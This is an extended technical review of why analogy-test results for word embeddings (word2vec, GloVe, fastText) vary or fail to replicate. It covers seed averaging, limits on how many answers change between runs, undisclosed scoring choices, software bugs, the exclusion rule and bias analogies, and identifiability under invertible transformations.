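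Averaging two runs reduced the standard deviation of the cosines by a factor of 1.28 to 1.39, close to the 1.41 (the square root of 2) expected if their errors are independent. As more runs were averaged, the reduced PIP loss continued to fall almost as fast as is theoretically possible. Neighbour lists also became more stable. Two averages of 32 runs shared 14 of the top 15 neighbours of "momentum", while two single runs shared 11.

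Averaging reduces random error but introduces a smaller systematic error. The average of two vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they point in exactly the same direction, and scaling it back to length 1 raises its cosines with other words. The mean cosine rose by between 1% and 22%, depending on the method and language.

Averaging eight runs had a mixed effect on analogy accuracy. The table shows Rettenmeier's results as changes in points. English is missing because it would have taken too much computation.

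| Language | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +1.8 | +1.1 | +5.9 |
| Finnish | +1.0 | +3.1 | +8.1 |
| Chinese | −0.2 | +6.4 | −3.9 |
| Czech | +1.8 | +2.7 | +0.1 |
| Portuguese | +0.9 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Polish | +0.9 | +2.6 | +1.9 |

Averaging the word vectors from repeated trainings improves GloVe in every language and word2vec in nearly every language, but fastText gains eight points in Finnish and loses almost four in Chinese. Averaging can lower accuracy because it settles near-ties in favour of whichever word leads on average. The averaged vectors will nearly always get a question right if single runs get it right 60% of the time, but may always get it wrong if single runs get it right 40% of the time. Rettenmeier suspects that fastText does poorly because the procedure averages whole-word vectors instead of the vectors of the character strings. That can't be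 the whole explanation, since the same procedure produced the large gains in Hindi and Finnish.

Longer training can also make embeddings more stable but less accurate. When Rettenmeier raised the number of passes over the Czech text from 5 to 40, fastText's reduced PIP loss fell by almost a fifth, but its accuracy also fell by 6.9 points.

An earlier experiment found larger gains for word2vec. In *Linear Ensembles of Word Embedding Models*, Muromägi, Sirts and Laur (2017) averaged ten runs on 240 million words of Estonian. Accuracy rose from 18.7% to 26.4%, averaged over six vector sizes, and at each size the combined embedding scored higher than the best of its ten components. The runs have to be aligned by a rotation or another transformation that preserves angles. When they allowed any linear transformation, which can also stretch the space, accuracy dropped to 8.1%. Their test had only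 259 questions, all about grammatical relations, so the size of the gain is uncertain. *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment* (2018) reports that averaging also helps across methods and corpora, for example when combining GloVe and word2vec vectors. Some of that gain may come from pooling different information rather than cancelling noise.

The best evidence that averaging runs removes noise and keeps real structure comes from historical text. Researchers had disputed whether rare words change meaning faster than common ones or only appear to because their embeddings are unstable. Rettenmeier trained embeddings on 20 decades of American English, and for comparison on the same texts divided at random into 20 batches, so that there was no real change of meaning between batches. With single word2vec runs, word frequency explained 30% of the variance in apparent change between decades and 7%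 between random batches. After averaging 32 runs, it explained 31% between decades and 0% between random batches. For GloVe, however, averaging only reduced the figure for random batches from 45% to 25%.

### How many answers can change

Two English fastText runs differ in accuracy by an average of about 0.24 percentage points, or about 45 of the roughly 19,000 questions whose words are all in the vocabulary. Many more answers may differ between the runs, because gains and losses cancel out in the accuracy score.

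The thesis does not report how many answers changed, but its figures are enough to calculate an upper limit. Let pᵢ be the probability that a run answers question i correctly. The probability that one of two independent runs answers it correctly and the other does not is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this over all N questions is the expected share of changed answers, D.

The same quantities determine how much the accuracy varies. A single answer, scored as 1 or 0, has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of accuracy, s², into a part from single answers and a part from answers that change together. In the present notation,

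s² = D/(2N) + C

where C is the sum of the covariances between all the different questions, divided by N². It is positive if questions tend to come out right or wrong together. Rearranging gives D = 2N(s² − C), so if C is not negative,

D ≤ 2Ns²

For English fastText, N is about 19,000 and s is 0.0021, so on average at most about 17% of answers, or some 3,200, change between two runs. The same calculation gives limits of 15% for English word2vec and 30% for GloVe. For Finnish fastText, the limit is 33% or 43%, depending on which of the two standard deviations is right, and either is too loose to be very informative. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves more generally that churn, the share of predictions that differ between two models, cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. For English fastText that limit would be 52%, so using the small variation in scores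 gives a considerably tighter one.

For Jordan's image classifiers, the standard deviation after 64 passes was 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 that independent errors would have produced. By the formulas above, 4.2% of answers changed between right and wrong, against a limit of 4.4%. After only four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with 0.22 for independent errors. About 10% of answers changed, while the limit was 63%. The limit is therefore a good estimate when errors are independent but a very loose one when they are not.

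Analogy tests probably fall somewhere in between. Rettenmeier found no sign of correlation between the cosines of word pairs that had no word in common, which suggests that unrelated questions vary independently. But many analogy questions share a word pair, so their answers may change together. Zhou and colleagues found that answers changed together in tests that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Across ten seeds, their model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.51 points on a test built from templates, where independent answers would have given 0.10. On a more varied test, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18. If the English analogy test resembled the varied one, about 9% of answers would change rather than 17%.

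The assumption that C is not negative can also be wrong. On one of the tests that Zhou and colleagues used, the standard deviation was 0.11 points, slightly below the 0.13 expected if the answers were independent. The true share of changed answers would then be about 40% above the limit, but with only ten runs, the difference may be due to chance.

No published study appears to have counted changed answers on an analogy test. The closest work measures other kinds of prediction. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) trained sentiment classifiers on embeddings and counted how many predictions changed when the embeddings came from different training data. Reordering the training examples of the simplest classifiers changed about as many predictions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) retrained chemistry models on bootstrapped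 data and found that the changes were concentrated in a minority of cases. When cases were ranked by how much two models disagreed, the top tenth contained 48% to 83% of all changed predictions, depending on the dataset. Ranking by a single model's own uncertainty worked less well. If analogy questions behave similarly, most answers are stable and a small group of questions accounts for most of the changes. Scoring two of the existing English runs question by question would be enough to check this.

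## Published analogy results that could not be reproduced

Random variation in training can be one reason a published analogy score cannot be reproduced, but it is often a minor one. Rettenmeier's English scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points between runs. Some undisclosed choices change the score by 10 to 50 points, and several of them are unrelated to training.

### Scoring the same vectors again

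In 2018, Grave and colleagues published fastText vectors for many languages. Novotný (2020), in *The Art of Reproducible Machine Learning*, rescored those vectors on the analogy tests for ten languages. Novotný did not retrain the vectors, so the random seed could not affect the scores.

To keep rare words from winning, evaluation programs limit the candidate answers to the most frequent words, but they don't agree on the limit. According to Novotný, it was a million words in the paper that introduced the 2013 test, 300,000 by default in the word2vec program and 200,000 in Grave's evaluation. Several well-known papers, including Bojanowski's on fastText, do not disclose it. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

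| Language | Published | 200,000 candidates | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 32.1 | 32.2 | 26.4 | 16.0 |
| Finnish | 70.3 | 71.2 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
| Polish | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 61.1 |
| French | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 71.9 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 |

With Grave's limit, Novotný came within one point of the published score in nine of the ten languages, and Italian was off by 3.2 points. With a limit of a million candidates, Hindi accuracy falls by half, and someone who had guessed that limit could easily have concluded that the published result was wrong. Novotný attributes the largest drops to small or noisy training data and names Hindi, French and Polish as the worst affected, but "French" is probably a slip for Finnish, which lost ten points while French lost two.

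A longer word list means that the right answer has to outscore more words, many of them rare and with poorly trained vectors. It can also add harder questions to the test, because the standard programs skip any question that contains a word outside the list. The drop may therefore come from both causes.

Analogy accuracy also depends on how the evaluation program handles capital letters. Most programs treat "Paris" and "paris" as the same word, though papers seldom mention it. When Novotný removed the distinction between upper and lower case, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 71.2% in Finnish but fell from 76.7% to 73.7% in French. In Turkish, the lower-case form of "I" has no dot, but a computer with US English settings converts "I" to the dotted "i". Switching the computer's language setting to Turkish raised Turkish accuracy from 57% to 61%.

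Scores also depend on coverage, the share of questions whose words all occur in the vocabulary. Rettenmeier found that the thesis's fastText scores agreed overall with those in Bojanowski's paper. Bojanowski's team lower-cased the training text and did not report coverage, so the remaining differences are hard to interpret.

Current embedding models, which assign vectors to whole sentences and documents, have the same problem. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes how a public leaderboard for such models replaced developers' self-reported scores with verified ones. Some models need "query:" or "passage:" before each text, and others need a different prompt for each type of task. The BGE models scored far below their reported results until the maintainers added support for such prefixes.

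### Undisclosed settings in training

Other settings affect the vectors themselves. Word2vec's CBOW version predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, which ignores word order. In Novotný's example, "unlike dogs, cats are" and "unlike cats, dogs are" give the same average, although different words should follow. A later version of fastText accounts for word order by multiplying each neighbour's vector, entry by entry, by a positional vector that depends on the neighbour's position. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) reported 87% on the English analogy test with fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, the best published result at the time. The paper does not give the positional vectors' initial values.

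Novotný tried several options on the English Wikipedia, a corpus 4% as large as the web collection behind the results he was trying to reproduce:

| Starting values of the positional vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No positional vectors | 65.52% |
| Same small range as ordinary word vectors | 50.96% |
| All ones | 75.02% |
| Wider range for both kinds of vector, uniform distribution | 74.31% |
| Wider range for both kinds of vector, square-normal distribution | 74.95% |

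The poor result comes from multiplying two small numbers. With 300 numbers per vector, ordinary starting values lie between −1/300 and 1/300, so the product of two of them is at most 1/90,000 in size, which makes training much slower. Starting the positional vectors at one avoids this, because multiplying by one changes nothing, but training then broke down with more than 600 numbers per vector.

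The scale of the starting values is a setting that fixes the range from which the program draws its numbers, while the seed determines which numbers it draws. Training 128 times with the small range would probably give 128 scores near 51%, but their close agreement would not show whether the scale was right. The difference between 51% and 75% is over 100 times the standard deviation that Rettenmeier found between English fastText runs, whereas the difference between 75.02% and 74.95% could easily be due to the seed.

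Programs that share a setting's name may also interpret it differently. Word2vec can merge words that often occur together, such as the two halves of "New York", into a single item. By Novotný's account, the original program computes

score = (times the pair occurs × words in the corpus) / (times the first word occurs × times the second word occurs)

and merges the pair if the score exceeds 100. Gensim replaces the number of words in the corpus with the number of different words in the vocabulary, and its threshold is 10. Suppose that two words each occur 20,000 times in a corpus of a billion words, 500 of those times side by side, and that the vocabulary has a million words. The original program gives the pair a score of 1,250 and merges it. Gensim gives it 1.25 and leaves it as two words. The papers that used this procedure disclosed neither the threshold nor how they lowered it on repeated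 passes.

A software error can even produce a false finding that replicates well. Researchers had repeatedly found that CBOW did worse than skip-gram. In *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020) traced much of the gap to a mistake shared by the original word2vec program, gensim and fastText. After each prediction, these programs should divide the correction to the neighbours' vectors by the number of neighbours. They omit this division, so with ten neighbours, each neighbour's vector moves ten times too far.

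İrsoy and colleagues wrote a program that could train with or without the mistake. On a test with several kinds of analogy, fixing it raised CBOW's accuracy from 76.8% to 82.1%, compared with 80.2% for skip-gram. They also tuned the learning rate separately for the corrected version, so some of the gain may come from the tuning. Retraining with new seeds would not have exposed the mistake, because every run of the faulty program contains it.

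### Claims that one method beats another

Many published analogy results compare methods, and the outcome depends on whether each method had equally good settings. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, built 672 sets of word vectors from one copy of the English Wikipedia. They took options that came with word2vec or GloVe, such as smoothing word frequencies by raising them to the power 3/4, and applied them to older methods wherever possible.

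One claim they examined came from Baroni and colleagues, who had reported in 2014 that trained embeddings consistently outperform methods based on counting. The simplest counting method uses the whole table of PMI values, with negative values set to zero, and does not compress it. Levy and colleagues also scored each method with two formulas. The addition formula is the vector-offset method. The multiplication formula chooses the word d with the highest value of

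cos(d, b) · cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

These are their accuracies on the 2013 test, in percent, with a context window of two words on each side:

| Settings | PMI table, addition | Skip-gram, addition | PMI table, multiplication | Skip-gram, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All optional settings off | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 55.2 |
| Word2vec's recommended settings | 55.3 | 59.9 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
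| Best settings for each method | 55.3 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 68.8 |

When analogies are solved by multiplication, the PMI table scores 10 points higher than skip-gram with all options off, but 1 point lower with the best settings. Under addition, skip-gram leads throughout, and tuning widens its lead from 4 points to 12. Baroni's team had used word2vec's recommended settings for word2vec but had left the matching options off for the counting methods.

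Levy and colleagues chose the best settings in the last row using the test questions, which inflates every method's score. They therefore also chose settings on one half of the questions and tested them on the other half. With the best window for each method, skip-gram's claimed advantage over the PMI table shrank to 3.7 points on the 2013 test, but it still led by 11 points on a second test of 8,000 purely grammatical questions.

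In the same comparison, Levy and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage over skip-gram that Pennington's team had reported for GloVe. Skip-gram scored 71.4% and GloVe 71.2% on the 2013 test. Rettenmeier's results suggest that a gap of 0.2 points could reverse with another seed, so neither method has a real lead there. On the grammatical test, skip-gram led clearly, by 64.5% to 59.9%. Levy and colleagues note that the earlier comparison had used different corpora for the two methods and had left out the grammatical test. It had also given only GloVe the option of adding each word's context vector to its word vector, which the new experiments extended to skip-gram.

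Levy and Goldberg had to revise their 2014 claim that the PMI table was about as good as skip-gram at analogies. That table had recorded each neighbour's position as well as its identity, which probably helped with grammar. Their earlier claim that multiplication beat addition held up for every method and on both tests.

Embeddings trained with different settings may have similar overall accuracy but differ on particular types of analogy. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, trained skip-gram on the same text with different context windows. Overall accuracy was 53% with a window of two words on each side and 58% with a window of ten. On third-person verb forms, however, the narrow window scored 70% and the wide one 44%, while on American cities and their states the narrow window scored 42% and the wide one 68%. A replication that used a different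 window might therefore come fairly close to the published total and still lead to different conclusions about which relations the embedding contains.

### The rule that excludes the question's own words

Without the rule against answering with a, b or c, "king − man + woman" often returns "king". To see why, take vectors of length 1 and these invented cosines:

| | king | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|
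| king | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| queen | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Each word's score is its cosine with "king", minus its cosine with "man", plus its cosine with "woman". This gives "king" 1 − 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.90 and "queen" 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80. The "man" and "woman" terms favour "queen" by 0.25, but the first term favours "king" by 0.35 because the cosine of "king" with itself is 1. "Queen" ranks first only after the rule removes "king".

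With real vectors, the method usually returns one of the question's own words unless a rule excludes them. When Linzen dropped that rule, the top answer was c, the word in the position of "king", in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same tendency with published GloVe vectors on a broader test of 98,000 questions on 40 relations. They concluded that the offset is typically too small to move the target away from c, so in practice the method searches the words around c.

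A replication can appear to fail even with unchanged vectors if its program omits the rule that excludes the question's own words from the possible answers. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, scored word2vec's published Google News vectors with and without this rule. Average accuracy across the categories of the 2013 test was 71% with the rule and 21% without it. With the multiplication formula, it fell from 73% to 45% when the rule was removed.

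The rule against answering with a word from the question is defensible, because a person completing "man is to woman as king is to" would not say "king" either, and every question in the 2013 test has four different words. Linzen grants the first point but objects that building the rule into the program makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word, without using the first two, gave the right answer 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still worked 45% of the time, because "bananas" is so close to "banana" that almost any small step will find it.

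Two runs can therefore have the same accuracy but different offsets. If "bananas" is the nearest neighbour of "banana" in both, both will produce the correct answer, even if the offset from singular to plural differs between them. Linzen recommends reporting the nearest-neighbour score alongside the usual one. The narrow-window vectors had the lowest total score, but by that standard they gave the best evidence of consistent offsets. They beat the nearest-neighbour baseline by 42 points, compared with 33 for the wide window.

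Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the similarity between c and the correct answer. They report about 59% for inflections such as "follow" and "follows", but only 8% for derived words such as "home" and "homeless", which tend to be further apart. The exclusion rule also makes some questions impossible to answer correctly. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is "white", which the rule forbids because it appears in the question.

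### "Man is to doctor"

The same rule distorts a well-known demonstration of gender bias. Researchers asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" and took a stereotyped answer as evidence that the embedding had absorbed prejudice from its text. Nissim and colleagues put three such questions to the Google News vectors:

| Question | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to | gynecologist | doctor |
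| he is to doctor as she is to | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to | homemaker | computer programmer |

The rule stops the program from repeating a word from the question, so it cannot answer "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer. Without the rule it does answer "doctor", but this doesn't prove the vectors are unbiased, because it then repeats a word from the question nearly every time. Nissim and colleagues maintain that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that analogies are a poor way to measure them. The answers also depend on wording, since replacing "man" and "woman" with "he" and "she" changes the answer from "gynecologist" to "nurse".

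Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced a different formula in 2016 to search for biased pairs. Its answer can change with the number of candidate words. For the first question, it gives "midwife" with the 50,000 most frequent words and "gynecologist" with the 100,000 most frequent, because "gynecologist" ranks 51,839th. The formula also has a threshold for how close two words must be. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.8 with the 50,000 words changes the answer to "doctors".

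Nissim and colleagues also tried to reproduce analogies from a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious stereotypes. In the first of the paper's three versions, Manzini's team had accidentally put the question the wrong way round, and so reported the reverse of the analogy that the program had produced. Nissim's team tested the third version on the same five embeddings, which differed in their seeds. They tried three formulas, because the paper did not make clear which one Manzini's team had used. With each formula, they could not reasonably reproduce four of the six analogies, even within the top ten answers. Under the vector-offset method without the exclusion rule, one of the reported answers had an average rank of 7,172.

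Randomness in training cannot explain this failure, because both teams used the same vectors. The remaining possible explanations are an unknown scoring procedure, selective choice of answers, or a mistake. Three of the six answers reported in the second version ranked between second and tenth rather than first, which is some evidence of selection.

### Published vectors from different corpora

Changing the corpus can affect some relations much more than others. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2019) scored seven published vector sets, each with a list of 200,000 candidates. GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and news got 78% of the semantic questions right, while those from Twitter got 50%. The gap was much smaller on the grammatical questions, 67% to 60%. Twitter users presumably write plurals and past tenses as often as anyone but mention the capitals of distant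 countries less. The Twitter vectors also had 200 dimensions rather than 300, so the corpus may not account for the whole gap.

In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors on a 2024 copy of Wikipedia and a large news archive to succeed the set Pennington's team released in 2014. They compared the two sets' answers question by question. With 50 dimensions per vector, the old set scored 46.2% on the 2013 analogy test and the new one 45.5%.

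Many individual answers changed despite that small difference. About 1,100 questions were right only with the 2014 vectors, and about 900 only with the 2024 vectors. If both counts refer to the full test of 19,544 questions, about 10% of answers changed between right and wrong. Of the roughly 9,000 questions that were right with the 2014 vectors, about 88% were also right with the 2024 vectors. No such count seems to exist for two runs on the same corpus with different random seeds.

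About half of the changes concerned geography. The 2024 vectors matched Bern with Switzerland when the question used one capital and its country as the example, but not when it used another. The paper cites Cairo and Egypt as both a success and a failure, so it is unclear which pairs helped. Carlson and colleagues observe that the relation between Bern and Switzerland was present in the vectors, but another word was sometimes slightly closer to the target. Most of the other changes involved near-synonyms. For "simple is to simpler as cold is to what?", the new vectors gave "cooler" instead of "colder". Both kinds of change appear to come from near-ties, which also alter neighbour lists.

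Besides the corpus, the vocabulary changed between 2014 and 2024, growing from 400,000 words to about 1.3 million, which may have meant more candidates for each answer. The new training text contains two copies of the news archive to balance the growth of Wikipedia. Nobody carefully documented the exact text and preprocessing of the 2014 set, so no one can retrain it exactly or determine how much of the 10% is due to the corpus, the settings and the seed.

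### An order of checks

After a failed replication, the most informative approach is to begin with the original vectors and change one more thing at each step:

1. Same vectors. Score the vectors that the original team released. If the result differs, training cannot be the cause.
2. Same scoring. Match the candidate list, the treatment of capital letters, the exclusion rule, the formula and the handling of questions with unknown words. Repeat the first check until all of these agree.
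3. Same recipe with a new seed. Train several times with the original program, text and hyperparameters, and see whether the published score falls within the spread of the new ones.
4. Same corpus with new settings. Change the hyperparameters or the software. Only at this step could the CBOW mistake have come to light.
5. New corpus. Failure here, after success at the earlier steps, suggests that the relation depends on the text.

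Many replications start near the end of this list because the original team did not release its vectors or describe its settings. If one fails, the replicators cannot tell which of several explanations is right, and they may also have made a mistake themselves. In *RECLAIM* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce results from machine-learning papers by running released material, retraining models or reimplementing methods. The most common procedural fault, found in 63 of 400 attempts, was reimplementing the method without checking the result.

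Bayes' rule shows how much more a failure on the original vectors reveals than a failure elsewhere. It gives the probability that a report is true after a replication has failed:

P(true | failure) = P(true) · P(failure | true) / [P(true) · P(failure | true) + P(false) · P(failure | false)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the report has a prior probability of 0.8 of being true, and that a false report fails to replicate 95% of the time. "True" here means only that the original team was right about its own model.

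If the replication uses another model, even a true report may well fail, because the corpus, settings and seed are all different. Let that happen 30% of the time. The result is

0.8 × 0.30 / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.43 = 0.56

The report is still slightly more likely to be true than false. If the replication uses the same vectors and the same scoring, a true report should almost never fail. With 2% for the occasional slip, the result is

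0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.016 / 0.206 = 0.08

One failure of this kind is enough to make the report very doubtful.

The 2% figure is plausible once the scoring is known. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* reports 72% for GloVe vectors from Wikipedia and news. Carlson and colleagues report 71.7% for the 2014 release, and the scores for the two halves of the test in *Wide range screening* combine to 72%. All three papers appear to have scored the same vectors.

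The order of the checks matters because the first ones take little effort and determine how to read the later ones, although it does not change the final probability under Bayes' rule. Suppose that the report passes the check on its own vectors and then fails in another model. If the two outcomes are independent given whether the report is true, the probability that it is true is 0.96, so the failure mainly shows that the result does not carry over to the other model.

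Undisclosed scoring removes most of this advantage. If the candidate list or the treatment of capital letters is unknown, a true report might fail on its own vectors 30% of the time. A failure would then leave the probability that the report is true at 0.56, no lower than after a failure in another model. The Manzini replication is an intermediate case, since Nissim's team had the right vectors but had to guess the formula. If a true report had a 10% chance of failing under those conditions, a failure would leave the probability at 0.30.

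## Equal training loss, different analogies

Even a team that matches the text, program and settings of an earlier study may get different analogies, because embeddings with very different cosines can fit the same text equally well. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) examines how this affects test scores. A property of an embedding is identifiable if it is the same in every optimal solution for a given training objective and dataset. The cosines between word vectors, which decide analogy answers, are not identifiable in word2vec or GloVe.

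### Changes that leave the loss alone

Word2vec's training formula depends only on the dot products of word vectors w with context vectors u, and rotation is just one of many changes that preserve them. Take any invertible matrix C, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix can undo. Multiply every word vector by C and every context vector by C⁻ᵀ, the inverse of C's transpose. The new dot product is

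(Cw) · (C⁻ᵀu) = wᵀCᵀC⁻ᵀu = w · u

The two matrices in the middle cancel, so the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to minimise, stays exactly the same. The constants that GloVe adds to the dot products don't affect this.

The cosine between two word vectors, however, can change. The dot product of w₁ and w₂ becomes w₁ᵀCᵀCw₂, and CᵀC does not generally cancel. All cosines stay the same only if CᵀC is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that C is a rotation, a reflection, a uniform scaling or a combination of these.

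For vectors of d numbers, C has d² entries. Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling leave the cosines unchanged. Rotations and reflections account for d(d − 1)/2 degrees of freedom and scaling for one, which leaves d(d + 1)/2 − 1. With the usual 300 numbers per vector, there are 45,149 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the loss.

The similarity between two words can change drastically while the loss stays the same. *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification* (Mu, Yang and Zheng, 2018) gives an example with two words at (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. A matrix with rows (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25) moves them to (0.75, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25), where their cosine is 0.992. Two words that looked unrelated now look like near-synonyms.

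### A question whose answer changes

Suppose the target vector, woman − man + king, is (1, 1, 1), and the two leading candidates are "queen" and "prince". Let C be the matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged, divides the second by five and doubles the third. Multiplying the three input vectors by C also multiplies the target by C, so the target changes in the same way as the word vectors.

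| | Before | Cosine with target | After | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target | (1, 1, 1) | | (1, 0.2, 2) | |
| queen | (1, 1, 1.3) | 0.992 | (1, 0.2, 2.6) | 0.995 |
| prince | (1, 1.5, 1) | 0.980 | (1, 0.3, 2) | 0.999 |

The answer changes from "queen" to "prince". The context vectors change in the opposite way to the word vectors, with their second coordinate multiplied by five and their third halved. For example, the context vector (2, 1, 1) becomes (2, 5, 0.5), and its dot product with "queen" stays 4.3.

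"Queen" originally misses the target by 0.3 in the third coordinate, and "prince" misses it by 0.5 in the second. C doubles the first error to 0.6 and cuts the second to 0.1, so "prince" becomes the closer word. When queen − king equals woman − man exactly, the four words form a parallelogram, and multiplying by C keeps the two differences equal. "Queen" then lies exactly on the target whatever C is. C can therefore change the answer only when the parallelogram is approximate, as it is for most real analogies.

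This guarantee assumes that the program does the arithmetic on the original vectors. Many programs first scale every vector to length 1, which can distort even an exact parallelogram. If queen were at (3, 1) in the original toy vocabulary, the parallelogram would be exact, but after scaling, a word at (3, 2) would have a higher cosine similarity to the result of the arithmetic (0.981) than queen would (0.894).

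Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove a related result for language models that predict the next word. If two models have vectors with the same number of dimensions and give identical predictions, and one model's vectors use every direction of the space, then an invertible matrix relates the two models. So if "easy" minus "easiest" is parallel to "lucky" minus "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in the other. If some directions have no effect on the predictions, the vectors can differ arbitrarily in those directions, and differences that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in the other. A word embedding with 300 dimensions and tens of thousands of context vectors should normally use every direction.

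### How far test scores can move

Carrington and colleagues measured the effect on two published sets of 300-dimensional vectors, one from GloVe, trained on Wikipedia and news, and one from word2vec, trained on Google News. They multiplied each set by 1,000 random diagonal matrices, which scale each coordinate separately, and by 1,000 random triangular matrices. They then scored the results on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999, which compare cosines with human ratings of word similarity. The scores varied substantially, especially with diagonal matrices, perhaps because a diagonal entry close to zero nearly removes a coordinate.

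They also searched for the diagonal matrix that gave the highest score, and tried a constraint that leaves only rotations and reflections free. The constraint requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated across the vocabulary and equal in overall size. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings:

| Test and vectors | Original | With the constraint | Best stretching found |
|---|---|---|---|
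| WordSim-353, GloVe | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| WordSim-353, word2vec | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| SimLex-999, GloVe | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| SimLex-999, word2vec | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

On WordSim-353, the original word2vec vectors beat the GloVe vectors by 0.099, but by only 0.004 under the constraint. Much of a published difference between two methods can therefore depend on which of many equally good solutions each team happened to evaluate.

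The last column exaggerates what stretching can achieve. The search adjusted 300 numbers to fit the ratings of 353 or 999 word pairs, and Carrington and colleagues warn that anyone using such a matrix would have to check it on other data. The random matrices are also extreme, because among 300 random diagonal entries, the largest is typically hundreds of times the smallest. None of the experiments used analogy questions, so they do not show how many analogy answers would change.

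Methods that compress a table of counts with a singular value decomposition give each coordinate a singular value, which measures how much of the table that coordinate accounts for. Researchers often multiply each coordinate by a power of its singular value and choose the power that gives the best test score. Every power fits the table equally well, as long as the context vectors change to match. In a test on historical American English, Carrington and colleagues replaced the singular values with arbitrary numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the scores were about as good.

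They suggest that picking the best of several training runs may likewise amount to a random search through equally good solutions. That would be true only if separate runs produced differently stretched vectors. The original GloVe vectors are some evidence that they don't, because they scored near the top of the range produced by the random matrices, whereas an arbitrary pick would more likely have scored near the middle.

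### Why gradient descent avoids most of the freedom

Training is more likely to reach some of the best solutions than others, because it starts from small numbers and repeatedly moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This procedure, called gradient descent, keeps the word vectors and context vectors in balance.

The simplest case has one word and one context, each with a single number, w and u, and a loss ℓ that depends only on their product. If the steps are very small, the numbers change at the rates

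dw/dt = −ℓ′(wu) · u and du/dt = −ℓ′(wu) · w

The difference between their squares then changes at the rate

d(w² − u²)/dt = −2ℓ′(wu) · wu + 2ℓ′(wu) · wu = 0

*Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) uses this case, with a squared loss, to introduce the general case. If both numbers start near zero, their squares stay nearly equal during training. For a product of 6, training arrives at about 2.45 × 2.45, although 1 × 6 and 2 × 3 give the same product.

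Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, give the proof for whole matrices and any differentiable loss that depends only on their product. Let the rows of W be the word vectors and the rows of U the context vectors, and let G contain the slope of the loss with respect to each dot product. Then

dW/dt = −GU and dU/dt = −GᵀW

Both WᵀW and UᵀU change at the rate −WᵀGU − UᵀGᵀW, so the difference between them never changes:

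WᵀW − UᵀU = constant

Each diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of squares of one coordinate over all the words, and each off-diagonal entry is the sum of products of two coordinates. The constant is close to zero when the starting values are small. As *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) also notes, a small initial imbalance stays small.

Balance rules out stretching. Suppose that WᵀW and UᵀU both equal S, and that S is invertible. Applying C turns the first into CSCᵀ and the second into C⁻ᵀSC⁻¹. These are equal only if

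CᵀC · S · CᵀC = S

The only solution is CᵀC = I, the identity matrix, so C must be a rotation or a reflection, and neither affects cosines. In the "queen" and "prince" example, C multiplies the second coordinate's sum of squares by 0.04 for the words and by 25 for the contexts. If the two sums were equal before, the contexts' sum is now 625 times the words' sum, an imbalance that gradient descent from small starting values would not produce.

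Results from real training runs are consistent with this account. Rettenmeier's three cosines between "cat" and "dog" were within 0.006 of one another, which would be very unlikely if each run stretched the space differently.

The argument has several limits:

- Step size. Real steps are not infinitely small. According to Sabanayagam and Lucey, each update can add an imbalance proportional to the square of the step size. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) notes that matrices stay approximately balanced throughout training if the starting values and the learning rate are small.
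- Type of optimiser. Some training methods adjust the step for each number separately, and the balance law does not hold for them in general. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) left such adaptive methods as an open problem. The original GloVe program uses one, AdaGrad, so the argument applies to word2vec more directly than to GloVe.
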